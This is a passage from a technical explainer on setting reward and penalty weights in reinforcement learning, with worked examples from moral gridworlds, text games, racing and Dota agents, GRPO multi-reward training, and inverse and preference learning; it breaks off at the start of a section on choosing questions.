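Under the first ranking, a 0.5% chance of pushing someone counts as much as five deaths. A high score therefore mostly reflects the top norm. For example, standing by and diverting differ by two deaths but by only 0.002 in score.

The default training reward is separate from this score. It gives +100 for reaching the goal, −100 if the agent itself comes to harm, and −0.1 on other steps, following the formula in the paper's appendix (the main text gives −1 per step). Harm to others has no effect on this reward, so the designer has to penalize it through a separate moral cost.

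Rosen and colleagues tested a random policy and four learning agents. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, received either the default reward alone or the default reward minus 50 times the moral cost. Two other agents used constrained training, which tries to keep the cost below a limit. These are four of the 14 combinations of chain and scenario:

| Chain and scenario | Random | Default reward | Penalty of 50 × cost | PPO with constraint multiplier | Other constrained method |
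|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, standard lever problem | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 |
| Utility, Switch7 (several levers) | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 |
| Dual-Process, PushOrSwitch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 |
| Dual-Process with agent harm, PushOrSwitch with self-sacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 |

The hand-set penalty scored best in all 14. Rosen and colleagues call it reward shaping, although the penalty is based on real outcomes and broken rules. They highlight the rise from 0.192 with the default reward to 0.996 with the penalty in the last row, but random actions scored 0.955 there, so the rise is due more to the default reward's poor score than to the penalty's good one. The standard lever problem is better evidence for the penalty, because random actions scored only 0.297.

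The result doesn't show that hand-set penalties beat constraints in general. The constrained agents had a cost limit of zero, which no policy can meet when some harm is unavoidable, and they ran on a different software library. The moral cost also uses the same norm weights as the final score, so the experiment tests how well agents follow the given weights, not whether those weights are right.

Scores on individual norms show the effect of the −100 for harm to the agent. With the default reward, agents protected themselves but protected humans poorly. With the penalty, they protected humans almost perfectly but protected themselves poorly, as the chains require when the two conflict.

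### Harm in text games

MoralityGym's worlds contain only a few kinds of harm. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player can type commands to steal, kill, help or lie in many different situations. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally relevant event.

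Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and its degree from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3 and theft has degree 2. A failed attempt counts one degree lower, with a minimum of 1, so attempted theft has degree 1. Hendrycks and colleagues measure an agent's immorality by adding up the degrees of its harmful acts towards others. The degrees only rank the acts, but adding them makes three attempted thefts equal to one murder. A designer who copied these numbers into a reward would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

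Hendrycks and colleagues also checked the games' own rewards against the labels. They used walkthroughs in which experts reach the maximum score with few unnecessary immoral acts. In these walkthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives nothing for helping an old man. An agent trained on these rewards would therefore learn some harmful acts because they earn points, and would have no reason to avoid others.

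To counter this, they added a language model that judges whether an action is immoral and used its judgement to steer the agent's choices. The agents made similar progress in the games with significantly less immoral behaviour. *TextQuests* (2025) reused the game files and labels in a benchmark for language models on the same 25 games.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2026), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of 134 text games with labels for harms such as killing, stealing and deception. On ten of the games, they compared an agent trained only on game reward with one also trained with a harm penalty. They then tried correcting the first agent after training. Classifiers estimated how likely each available action was to involve a given harm, and the final policy mixed these estimates with the agent's action probabilities.

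| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Ethical violations, random agent = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Game reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Harm penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Equal mix of trained agent and classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 |

The training penalty removed about nine-tenths of the excess violations and reduced points by 7%. The classifier alone had slightly fewer violations but scored no more points than random play, since it ignores the game's goals. It did much better on whichever harm it targeted, with killings falling to 50 and deception to 65 when each was the target.

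Mujtaba and colleagues also found that less killing tends to go with more deception. They suggest that the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. A designer who penalises only killing may therefore get an agent that lies more. That might be acceptable, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

### Computing an ethical weight

Once the designer has defined the moral rules, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can calculate how heavily to weight them. They keep the task reward R₀ separate from an ethical reward, which gives −1 for each broken norm and up to +1 for a praiseworthy action. The agent trains on

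R₀ + w × ethical reward

and the aim is to find the smallest w above which every optimal policy is ethical. They define a policy as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much reward for praiseworthy actions as any policy can. Among the ethical policies, the best is the one with the highest task return.

In one example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can take the garbage to a bin, which is slower, or throw it aside and risk hitting another agent. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Hitting the other agent breaks a norm, and using the bin is praiseworthy.

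The first step is to compute the convex hull, which here means the policies that are optimal for at least one positive choice of weights. There are three:

| Policy | Expected task return | Expected ethical return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

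Next, the method picks the policy with the highest ethical return and the runner-up. Finally, it finds the weight at which their totals are equal:

0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 0.84/0.12 = 7

Any weight above 7 makes the ethical policy the only optimal one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, and a simple learning algorithm found the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

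The formula is the same as the earlier one for the robot's injury penalty. A new algorithm finds the relevant pair of policies, so the designer doesn't have to guess which shortcut the agent is most likely to take.

The smallest sufficient weight leaves little margin for error. At a weight of 7.1, the totals for the best two policies are 2.294 and 2.282, so an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could settle on the wrong one. At a weight of 20, the gap grows from 0.012 to 1.56. A designer who expects imperfect training should choose a weight well above the minimum.

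The proof that such a weight always exists requires a task with finitely many states and actions, norms that do not contradict one another, and at least one ethical policy. The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, so the learning algorithm has to find one. In PushOrSwitch, a norm against pushing and a norm against letting anyone die leave no ethical policy, so the guarantee does not apply. It also fails for the robot if the robot has a duty to deliver and every useful route carries some risk of injury. The designer would then need a standard based on the lowest achievable risk, as with the minmax penalty.

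### Moral rewards for a language model

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested hand-written moral rewards on Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model. The model played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

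The deontological reward gave −3 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated on the previous move. It resembles a perpetration feature because it is based on a rule about the agent's own conduct. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. Tennant and colleagues also trained some models only on the model's own points, and others on those points with the −3 penalty. All versions gave −6 for an answer that was not a legal move.

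Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model rewarded only for its own points learned to defect. The deontological reward almost eliminated defection against cooperators, and the utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. When the reward combined points and the penalty, the model cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators. This fits the size of the penalty, since defecting earns one point more than cooperating on any single move, whatever the opponent does, and a penalty of 3 more than cancels that gain.

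Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new names for the two actions. The deontological model almost always kept to its rule. The utilitarian model went on cooperating even in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1. This is because it was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always adds two points to the joint total, so always cooperating earns the same reward as maximising the total. Adding training games where defection helps everyone would have rewarded the two strategies differently.

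A more basic weakness was that the models had partly learned which action name to choose. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original names, the models kept choosing the same names, so the selfish model looked moral and the moral ones looked worse. On prompts without stated payoffs, the choices moved closer to random, though the morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation. The models' good results on other games are therefore weak evidence that they had learned a general moral rule. Larger models may generalise better, but the experiment used only one size of model.

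The deontological reward requires only the opponent's last move, whereas the utilitarian one requires everyone's payoffs, which a real agent often can't observe.

### Ranked duties in a single number

All these rewards end up as a single number, but *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that keeping each moral aim as a separate reward may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from one number.

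Knoks and Slavkovik give a philosophical version of the objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but stop to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which is why you owe your friend an apology. A single moral reward lets an action be good or bad in only one respect, and it treats moral reasons as amounts that can always be added up.

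Separate rewards solve part of this problem. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier method to a ranking of safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement is the agent's own task. The agent learns different behaviour when the order changes. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this method an improvement but object that a fixed ranking gives moral reasons the same relative importance in every situation. For example, a promise may matter less than a child's life but more than some other benefit. They also point out that if achievement ranks above a moral value, the agent will sometimes put its task before that value.

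The best reply separates choosing an action from explaining it. In a finite task, a weighted sum can reproduce any strict ranking of duties if the higher duties get weights large enough that the lower ones can't outweigh them. Where a duty's importance depends on the situation, the designer can use combined features, such as "promise broken when no life was at risk". The designer can also record each feature's contribution before adding them up, so the broken promise stays on record even when the child's life outweighs it. This record shows what the reward counted, but not why a trained policy chose as it did.

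Long rankings can produce weights too far apart to add accurately. With β = 0.01, MoralityGym's formula gives the top norm in a chain of seven a weight of about 2 trillion. Training software often uses numbers with about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase the lowest norms' contributions to any sum that included the top norm's. The alternative is an algorithm that optimises the norms one after another, but Rosen and colleagues note that researchers have tested this approach comparatively little.

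Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a dilemma in which conflicting norms matter equally. A weighted sum can give both options the same moral penalty, but the other weights then break the tie. If the robot can save only one of two people, and one of them is a step closer, a step penalty of 0.1 is enough to make it save the closer person.

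## How weights act during training

Most of the calculations so far assume that the agent finds the policy with the highest expected return. During training, it has only rough estimates of return from the actions it has tried. The weights affect both which actions it tries and how accurate its estimates become, so the agent can fail to learn the best policy under a reward function, even when that policy is excellent.

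### Penalties that stop exploration

High penalties can stop an unskilled agent from practising, as with the clumsy delivery robot. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this problem in a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded velocity. The agent could learn to ignore the command and stand still because this kept several penalties low.

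When the clumsy robot gives up, its average return rises from −94 to −70 and its injuries fall to zero, which can look like progress on the training curves. The designer needs a separate curve for deliveries to see that they have stopped too.

The Solo12 researchers raised the penalties gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest, by multiplying them all by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1. For the delivery robot, the designer can work out how fast to go. If the robot injures someone on a fraction q of its trips, and the penalty has size P, setting off returns 6 − qP and waiting returns −70. The robot therefore keeps moving as long as P is below 76/q:

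| Injuries per trip | Largest penalty that keeps it moving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 760 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 76,000 |
| 1 in 66,000 | about 5,000,000 |

A penalty that increases on a fixed schedule could grow faster than the robot improves. Tying each increase to the measured injury rate is safer.

In *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent first learned to reach its goal with no collision penalty. The researchers then introduced the penalty and gradually raised it. They note that the changing penalty gives the value estimator noisy targets. Designers who train on stored experience can reduce this problem by storing the outcome features and recalculating each reward with the current weights.

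Starting with a simpler reward doesn't help if the final reward makes standing still worthwhile. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained simulated pedestrians with a simple speeding penalty, then switched to a reward for saving energy. This two-stage training did best in all but one scenario. But in some versions the agents ended up standing still, and keeping the early progress required either adding a potential term or not discounting future rewards.

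Designers can also encourage exploration directly. Rudin and colleagues gave their walking robot an exploration bonus and removed it after a few training iterations. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. When collisions ended the episode, an agent without a guidance term ended up colliding in every training episode. Most steps had a negative reward, so the agent may have learned to crash partly because ending the episode early limited its losses. The researchers instead let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized each step it spent inside one.

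An early penalty can also speed up learning. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a robot hand took much longer to learn proper fingertip use when trained without a collision penalty, because it could force its fingertips into the simulated piano. It reached the same final score with or without the penalty. The penalty did no harm because the hand could avoid it and still practise playing.

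### Rare penalties and noisy estimates

Two penalties with the same average can take very different numbers of trips to learn from. Suppose one robot loses 1,000 on one trip in 200, and another loses 5,000,000 on one trip in a million. Both lose 5 per trip on average, but the standard deviation is about 71 for the first robot and 5,000 for the second. Estimating the average with a standard error of 1 takes about 5,000 trips in the first case and 25 million in the second.

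In the second robot's training curve, the return looks steady for a long time and then drops sharply. A single injury lowers the average of a 1,000-trip batch by 5,000. The estimated value of the lobby drops too, then drifts back up over many safe trips.

Large penalties also disturb the neural networks that estimate returns. With the usual squared-error loss, the size of an update is proportional to the error, so an error of 5,000,000 changes the network 500,000 times as much as an error of 10. Because the network uses the same parameters for many states, the update can spoil its estimates for other states.

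In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, with some penalties that grew with the square of speed. The large values made value learning unstable, so the team limited the size of each network update, a method called gradient clipping. On the fastest track, they also made the off-course penalty proportional to speed, so tripling the speed tripled the penalty instead of multiplying it by nine.

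Designers can also make accidents more common in the training data. When the racing agent lost control during an evaluation on that track, Wurman and colleagues saved the state from shortly before and started more training episodes from it. The delivery robot could likewise start many episodes in a crowded lobby.

### Clipping and rescaling rewards

Some training code clips rewards, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. This keeps updates small but changes the task. The table shows the delivery robot's returns before and after clipping the total reward on each step.

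| Trajectory | Original | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in 40 steps | 6 | −2.9 |
| Delivery in 40 steps, one injury | −994 | −3.8 |
| Destroyed on step 1 | −100.1 | −1 |
| No delivery, time-out | −70 | −20.9 |

An injury now lowers the return by only 0.9, as much as nine extra steps. A robot that starts beside a stairwell would get the highest clipped return by driving into it if the door is more than 20 steps away. A training curve that shows only clipped rewards will rise as the robot learns to do this, so the designer should plot the unclipped return too.

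Dividing every weight by 1,000 would preserve the ratios, but a delivery would then be worth 0.01, which the network's errors could easily hide. Some code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. This has a similar drawback, because the first injury suddenly increases the divisor and shrinks all the other rewards.

Gradient clipping leaves the reward unchanged, but it can still weaken a rare penalty. Suppose the lobby route returns 6 on 999 trips in 1,000 and −994 on the other, for an average of 5. If the code limits each trip's error to 10, the estimate x settles where upward and downward corrections balance:

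0.999 × (6 − x) = 0.001 × 10, which gives x = 5.99

Clipping each error before averaging makes the robot value the lobby as if the penalty for an injury were 10 instead of 1,000. Averaging over a batch before clipping causes less distortion. In a batch of 1,024 trips, one injury with a penalty of 1,000 changes the average error by about 1, which is well within the clipping limit. But a penalty of 5,000,000 would change it by almost 5,000, and clipping would remove nearly all of that effect.

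### What weight sweeps show

In a weight sweep, the designer trains a separate agent for each of several values of one weight, keeping the other weights fixed. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues trained over 500 policies this way in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), most of them for a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it, and sometimes a penalty for effort.

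| Weight varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, no effort penalty | 0 to 100 | Mostly failed at 0.25 and below; 100% success from 0.5 up |
| Distance, no effort penalty | 0.1 to 10 | Little effect on success; slower presses at some low weights |
| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Success tended to fall from about 2; above 10, three of the four effort measures largely prevented the task |

The success rate was the same with a bonus of 0.5 as with a bonus of 100. This would make sense if 0.5 is already enough to make pressing the button better than hovering beside it, because a larger bonus would then leave the best policy unchanged. Larger bonuses did slow training, however. Agents needed 12 million steps with a bonus of 8, 17 million with a bonus of 50, and 24 million with a bonus of 100.

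The safe range also depends on how often the agent receives the bonus. In another task, the arm had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus on every step it spent inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 reduced accuracy.

The effect of other weights changes suddenly at a threshold. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes sweeps in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds where agents received a penalty for side effects, such as disrupting patterns of living cells unrelated to their task.

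When the task was to remove patterns, small penalties all gave similar results. With penalties above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects then fell almost to zero as the agent stopped attempting the task. No penalty gave a good compromise, because safety improved only after performance had dropped sharply.

When the task was to create patterns, every agent in the sweep scored worse on a combined measure than an agent that did nothing. In a navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to walk through robust patterns instead of fragile ones. A designer who sees such results should examine the features and the training method, because further tuning of the penalty is unlikely to help.

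### OpenAI Five's reward table

Large projects have also relied on hand-set weights. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In 2019 it beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists its full reward, including these entries:

| Event | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | The actual goal |
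| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Progress towards the enemy base |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Progress towards the enemy base |
| Own hero's death | −1 | Staying alive |
| Each unit of gold gained | +0.006 | Building up resources |
| Each unit of experience | +0.002 | Growing stronger |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Offsetting part of the gold and experience earned by the kill |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Keeping to the assigned part of the map |

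Most entries are shaping rewards, meant to help the agent learn which of its many actions led to a win. The designers modelled them loosely on potential-based shaping but say its guarantees do not apply. The penalty for killing an enemy compensates for the large gold and experience rewards that a kill already brings.

Further rules changed the effective weights. Each hero's reward was reduced by the average reward of the enemy team, so one team's gain was always the other's loss. Heroes also become far more powerful as a game goes on, so late events would have dominated learning. To prevent this, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3 (6 × 0.216), while a win was still 5.

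The third rule, called team spirit, set how much of each hero's reward was shared across the team. At 0, a hero who died lost 1 and the others lost nothing, while at 1, all five lost 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, but they kept team spirit low early in training because individual rewards made the learning signal less noisy.

They also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It learned much more slowly than an agent trained with shaping, but its rating shows that the detailed table was not essential for competent play.

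### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy had to win races while following rules of sportsmanship that depend on a human steward's judgement. Wurman and colleagues tuned a weighted sum of these terms by hand:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Progress along the track | Driving fast |
| Off-course penalty | Discouraging cut corners |
| Wall penalty | Learning to avoid walls |
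| Tyre-slip penalty | Keeping control of the car |
| Passing bonus | Overtaking instead of following |
| Any-collision penalty | Avoiding contact, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | Avoiding bumps from behind, especially fast ones |
| Unsporting-collision penalty (one track) | Avoiding contact that the agent probably caused |

The passing bonus was symmetric, so the agent lost as much when an opponent gained ground as it earned by gaining ground itself. This prevented the agent from earning reward by repeatedly falling back and overtaking.

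The off-course penalty also made the agent faster. Without it, lap times were slower and far fewer laps stayed within the track limits.

The collision penalties were harder to get right. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early agents that lost reward for every collision, including those caused by opponents. These agents braked too cautiously and gave way too easily. With a very large penalty, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

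The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused, which would have been a perpetration feature. But the game recorded contact but not who was at fault, and the agent found loopholes in every hand-written rule for assigning blame. A week before the first public race, test drivers judged the agent far too aggressive.

The final reward combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for clear misconduct. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the larger ones discouraged serious offences without making the agent timid. By then the agent was also a better driver and had trained against a better mix of opponents. The team credits these two changes with removing its early over-caution. This fits the calculation for the clumsy robot, since a more skilled agent can tolerate a larger penalty.

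According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, the agent's team lost to four top human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and won the October rematch by 104 to 52. The weights were only one of many things that changed between those races.

### Several rewards for one language model

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a short response. In a popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

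*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step can make different reward combinations indistinguishable. The table compares two answers, A and B, using two rewards worth 0 or 1 each. The last column shows the paper's remedy, which is to normalise each reward separately before adding them.

| A earns | B earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
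| nothing | format | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| nothing | format and correctness | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| format | format and correctness | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| format | correctness | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO treats the first three rows alike, although B is better than A on two rewards in the second row and on only one in the first and third. Normalising each reward separately restores that difference, but the two rewards in the last row still cancel. Arguably they should cancel when their weights are equal, since the designer has declared them equally valuable.

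In tests of models that call software tools, separate normalisation raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead gave an accuracy of 29.3%, and the model never produced correctly formatted output.

#### Weights that have little effect

Normalisation can also cancel a weight. When all answers to a prompt are wrong and only the length reward differs between them, cutting its weight to a quarter also cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so the GRPO advantages stay the same.

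Liu and colleagues tested length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on a model trained to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On difficult competition problems, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. The pattern was the same with separate normalisation, where the weights do not cancel in this way. They attribute this to short answers being much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model optimises the length reward first.

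Giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct produced better results. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This combined feature also made later changes to the weight more predictable.

#### A weight that seemed to backfire

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models, Llama and Qwen, to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. The reward combined scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. They compared equal weights with a 3:1:1 weighting that gave syntax three times the weight of each of the other scores. The syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662 for Llama and hardly changed for Qwen.

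Rombach and colleagues suggest that the syntax-heavy reward depended too much on one score that varied little within each group, which made the advantages noisy. They recommend equal weights as the default. But they also ran two separate implementations of the equal-weight reward, which should have given the same results. These are Llama's syntax scores:

| Reward | With prior training on example diagrams | Without it |
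|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, first implementation | 0.926 | 0.664 |
| Equal weights, second implementation | 0.869 | 0.839 |
| Syntax weighted 3:1:1 | 0.662 | 0.769 |

In the last column, the values for two mathematically identical rewards differ by 0.175, and the value for the syntax-heavy reward falls between them. The statistical tests compared the trained models' diagrams for the same 105 descriptions, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs. The drop to 0.662 is therefore weak evidence about the weight's effect. A designer who sweeps weights should train several agents with each set, as Selder and colleagues did for many of their sets.

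#### Remedies beyond separate normalisation

Separate normalisation still gives more influence to rewards that vary within more groups. If a model earns a 0-or-1 reward with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both values is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

A group of four includes both values of a reward 88% of the time if the reward is earned half the time, but only 19% of the time if it is earned 5% of the time. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rarer reward's signal by the square root of the ratio of 88% to 19%, about 2.2 here, up to a cap. In the paper's tool-calling tests, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps with this method, compared with 19 for separate normalisation alone and 34 for GRPO. The final scores for this method and separate normalisation differed much less. Larger groups also helped, since a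 group of 16 would include both values of the rarer reward 56% of the time.

Other methods change the weights as training progresses. *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing, and it adjusts the weights by training stage. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight towards rewards that the model has not yet mastered.

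Correlated rewards cause a separate problem, similar to the one caused by overlapping features. If well-formatted answers also tend to be correct, adding the two normalised rewards counts their shared variation twice. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026) remove the correlation before adding the rewards. They show that this can give one of the original rewards a negative weight, so that training discourages something the designer wanted. With two rewards, their method also led to lower training reward than normalising each reward separately.

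*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting rewards can keep interfering with each other. It proposes combining policies instead of rewards.

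## Learning the weights from demonstrations and preferences

Someone who can't say how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid an injury may still be able to steer the robot through a good delivery or say which of two deliveries went better. Algorithms can fit weights to these demonstrations and comparisons, but the learned weights depend heavily on which situations people acted in or judged.

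### Weights from demonstrations

In their version of inverse reinforcement learning, Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise a weighted sum of known features. They average the summed features over the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's expected feature counts, μ_E, and then search for a policy with nearly the same counts. Starting from an arbitrary policy, their algorithm repeats three steps:

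1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Train a policy on those weights.
3. Measure the new policy's feature counts and add it to the list.

The algorithm stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε.

Suppose a demonstrator always steers the delivery robot through the basement, which takes 90 steps. The lobby takes 40 steps but is so crowded that the robot injures someone on one trip in ten. The demonstrator's counts of deliveries, injuries and steps (in hundreds) are (1, 0, 0.9). The arbitrary first policy idles until the time-out after 200 steps, so its counts are (0, 0, 2).

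| Round | Weights on delivery, injury, 100 steps | Best policy under these weights | Its counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, −1.1 | Lobby | 1, 0.1, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.23, −0.08, +0.14 | Basement, dawdling until step 199 | 1, 0, 1.99 |
| 3 | 0, −0.068, −0.004 | Basement | 1, 0, 0.9 |

The third policy matches the demonstrator, so the algorithm stops, but the weights it learned along the way are odd. In round 2 they reward extra steps, because the demonstrator took longer than the lobby policy. In round 3 they give deliveries no weight, because the policies closest to the demonstrator also deliver every parcel. The forum post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that the fitted reward function is really a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies tried so far.

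The guarantee concerns the policy instead of the weights. For any weight vector w of length at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the policy's counts are within ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return is within ε of the demonstrator's too, whatever the true weights are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a way around the ambiguity of rewards, since nobody has to recover the true weights.

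Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, a discount factor γ and an accepted failure probability δ, the number is

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With five features, a discount factor of 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 10 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the worst case is about 5,300 demonstrations. Their experiments needed far fewer. In a grid world with rewards in a few of its 64 regions, their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions.

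#### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng also tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway, where the agent's car was faster than all the others and could change lanes or leave the road. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style and picked a policy by inspection.

| Style | Share of time in collision, demonstrator → agent | Collision weight | Right-lane weight |
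|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0 → 0.0001 | −0.077 | +0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 → 0.133 | +0.234 | +0.058 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 → 0 | −0.106 | +0.093 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.060 → 0.057 | +0.108 | +0.059 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 → 0.054 | +0.009 | −0.510 |

The agent reproduced every driving style, including the dangerous ones. The signs of the weights mostly make sense, but their relative sizes imply poor trade-offs. In the first row, a quarter of a second in the right lane earns enough reward to offset a tenth of a second in collision. The agent still avoided other cars because steering around them on this road lost it little reward. If avoiding a car required a long detour, the same weights might favour crashing.

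### Weights from preferences

The usual assumption in preference learning, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher return but sometimes choose the other one. If the returns are G₁ and G₂, the model gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Equal returns give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The algorithm then chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable, by minimising

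loss = −Σ log P(the answer the person gave)

Suppose someone has to choose between the 40-step lobby route and the 90-step basement route. They reject the lobby if it injures one person in 1,000 trips but accept it at one in a million. The lobby saves 50 steps, worth 5, so with an injury penalty of size P:

- rejecting it at one in 1,000 means P/1,000 > 5, so P is above 5,000
- accepting it at one in a million means P/1,000,000 < 5, so P is below 5,000,000

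The table shows how the loss treats different penalties if the other weights stay fixed and each route's expected return serves as its G.

| Injury penalty | Predicted chance of rejecting at 1 in 1,000 | Predicted chance of accepting at 1 in a million | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 99.3% | 4.02 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 5,000,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
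| 50,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 45 |

The robot's original penalty of 1,000 clearly conflicts with the two answers. But every penalty between 10,000 and 1,000,000 has a loss below 0.02, so these answers are not enough to choose among penalties in that range.

Questions with obvious answers give even less information about the weights. If the person is asked whether a delivery with an injury is worse than one without, a penalty of 100 predicts the answer as well as a penalty of 5,000,000.

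The overall size of the weights also matters in this model. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the predicted answers more certain. If some set of weights agrees with every answer, doubling them always lowers the loss, so the fit needs a limit on their size.

#### Choosing the next question

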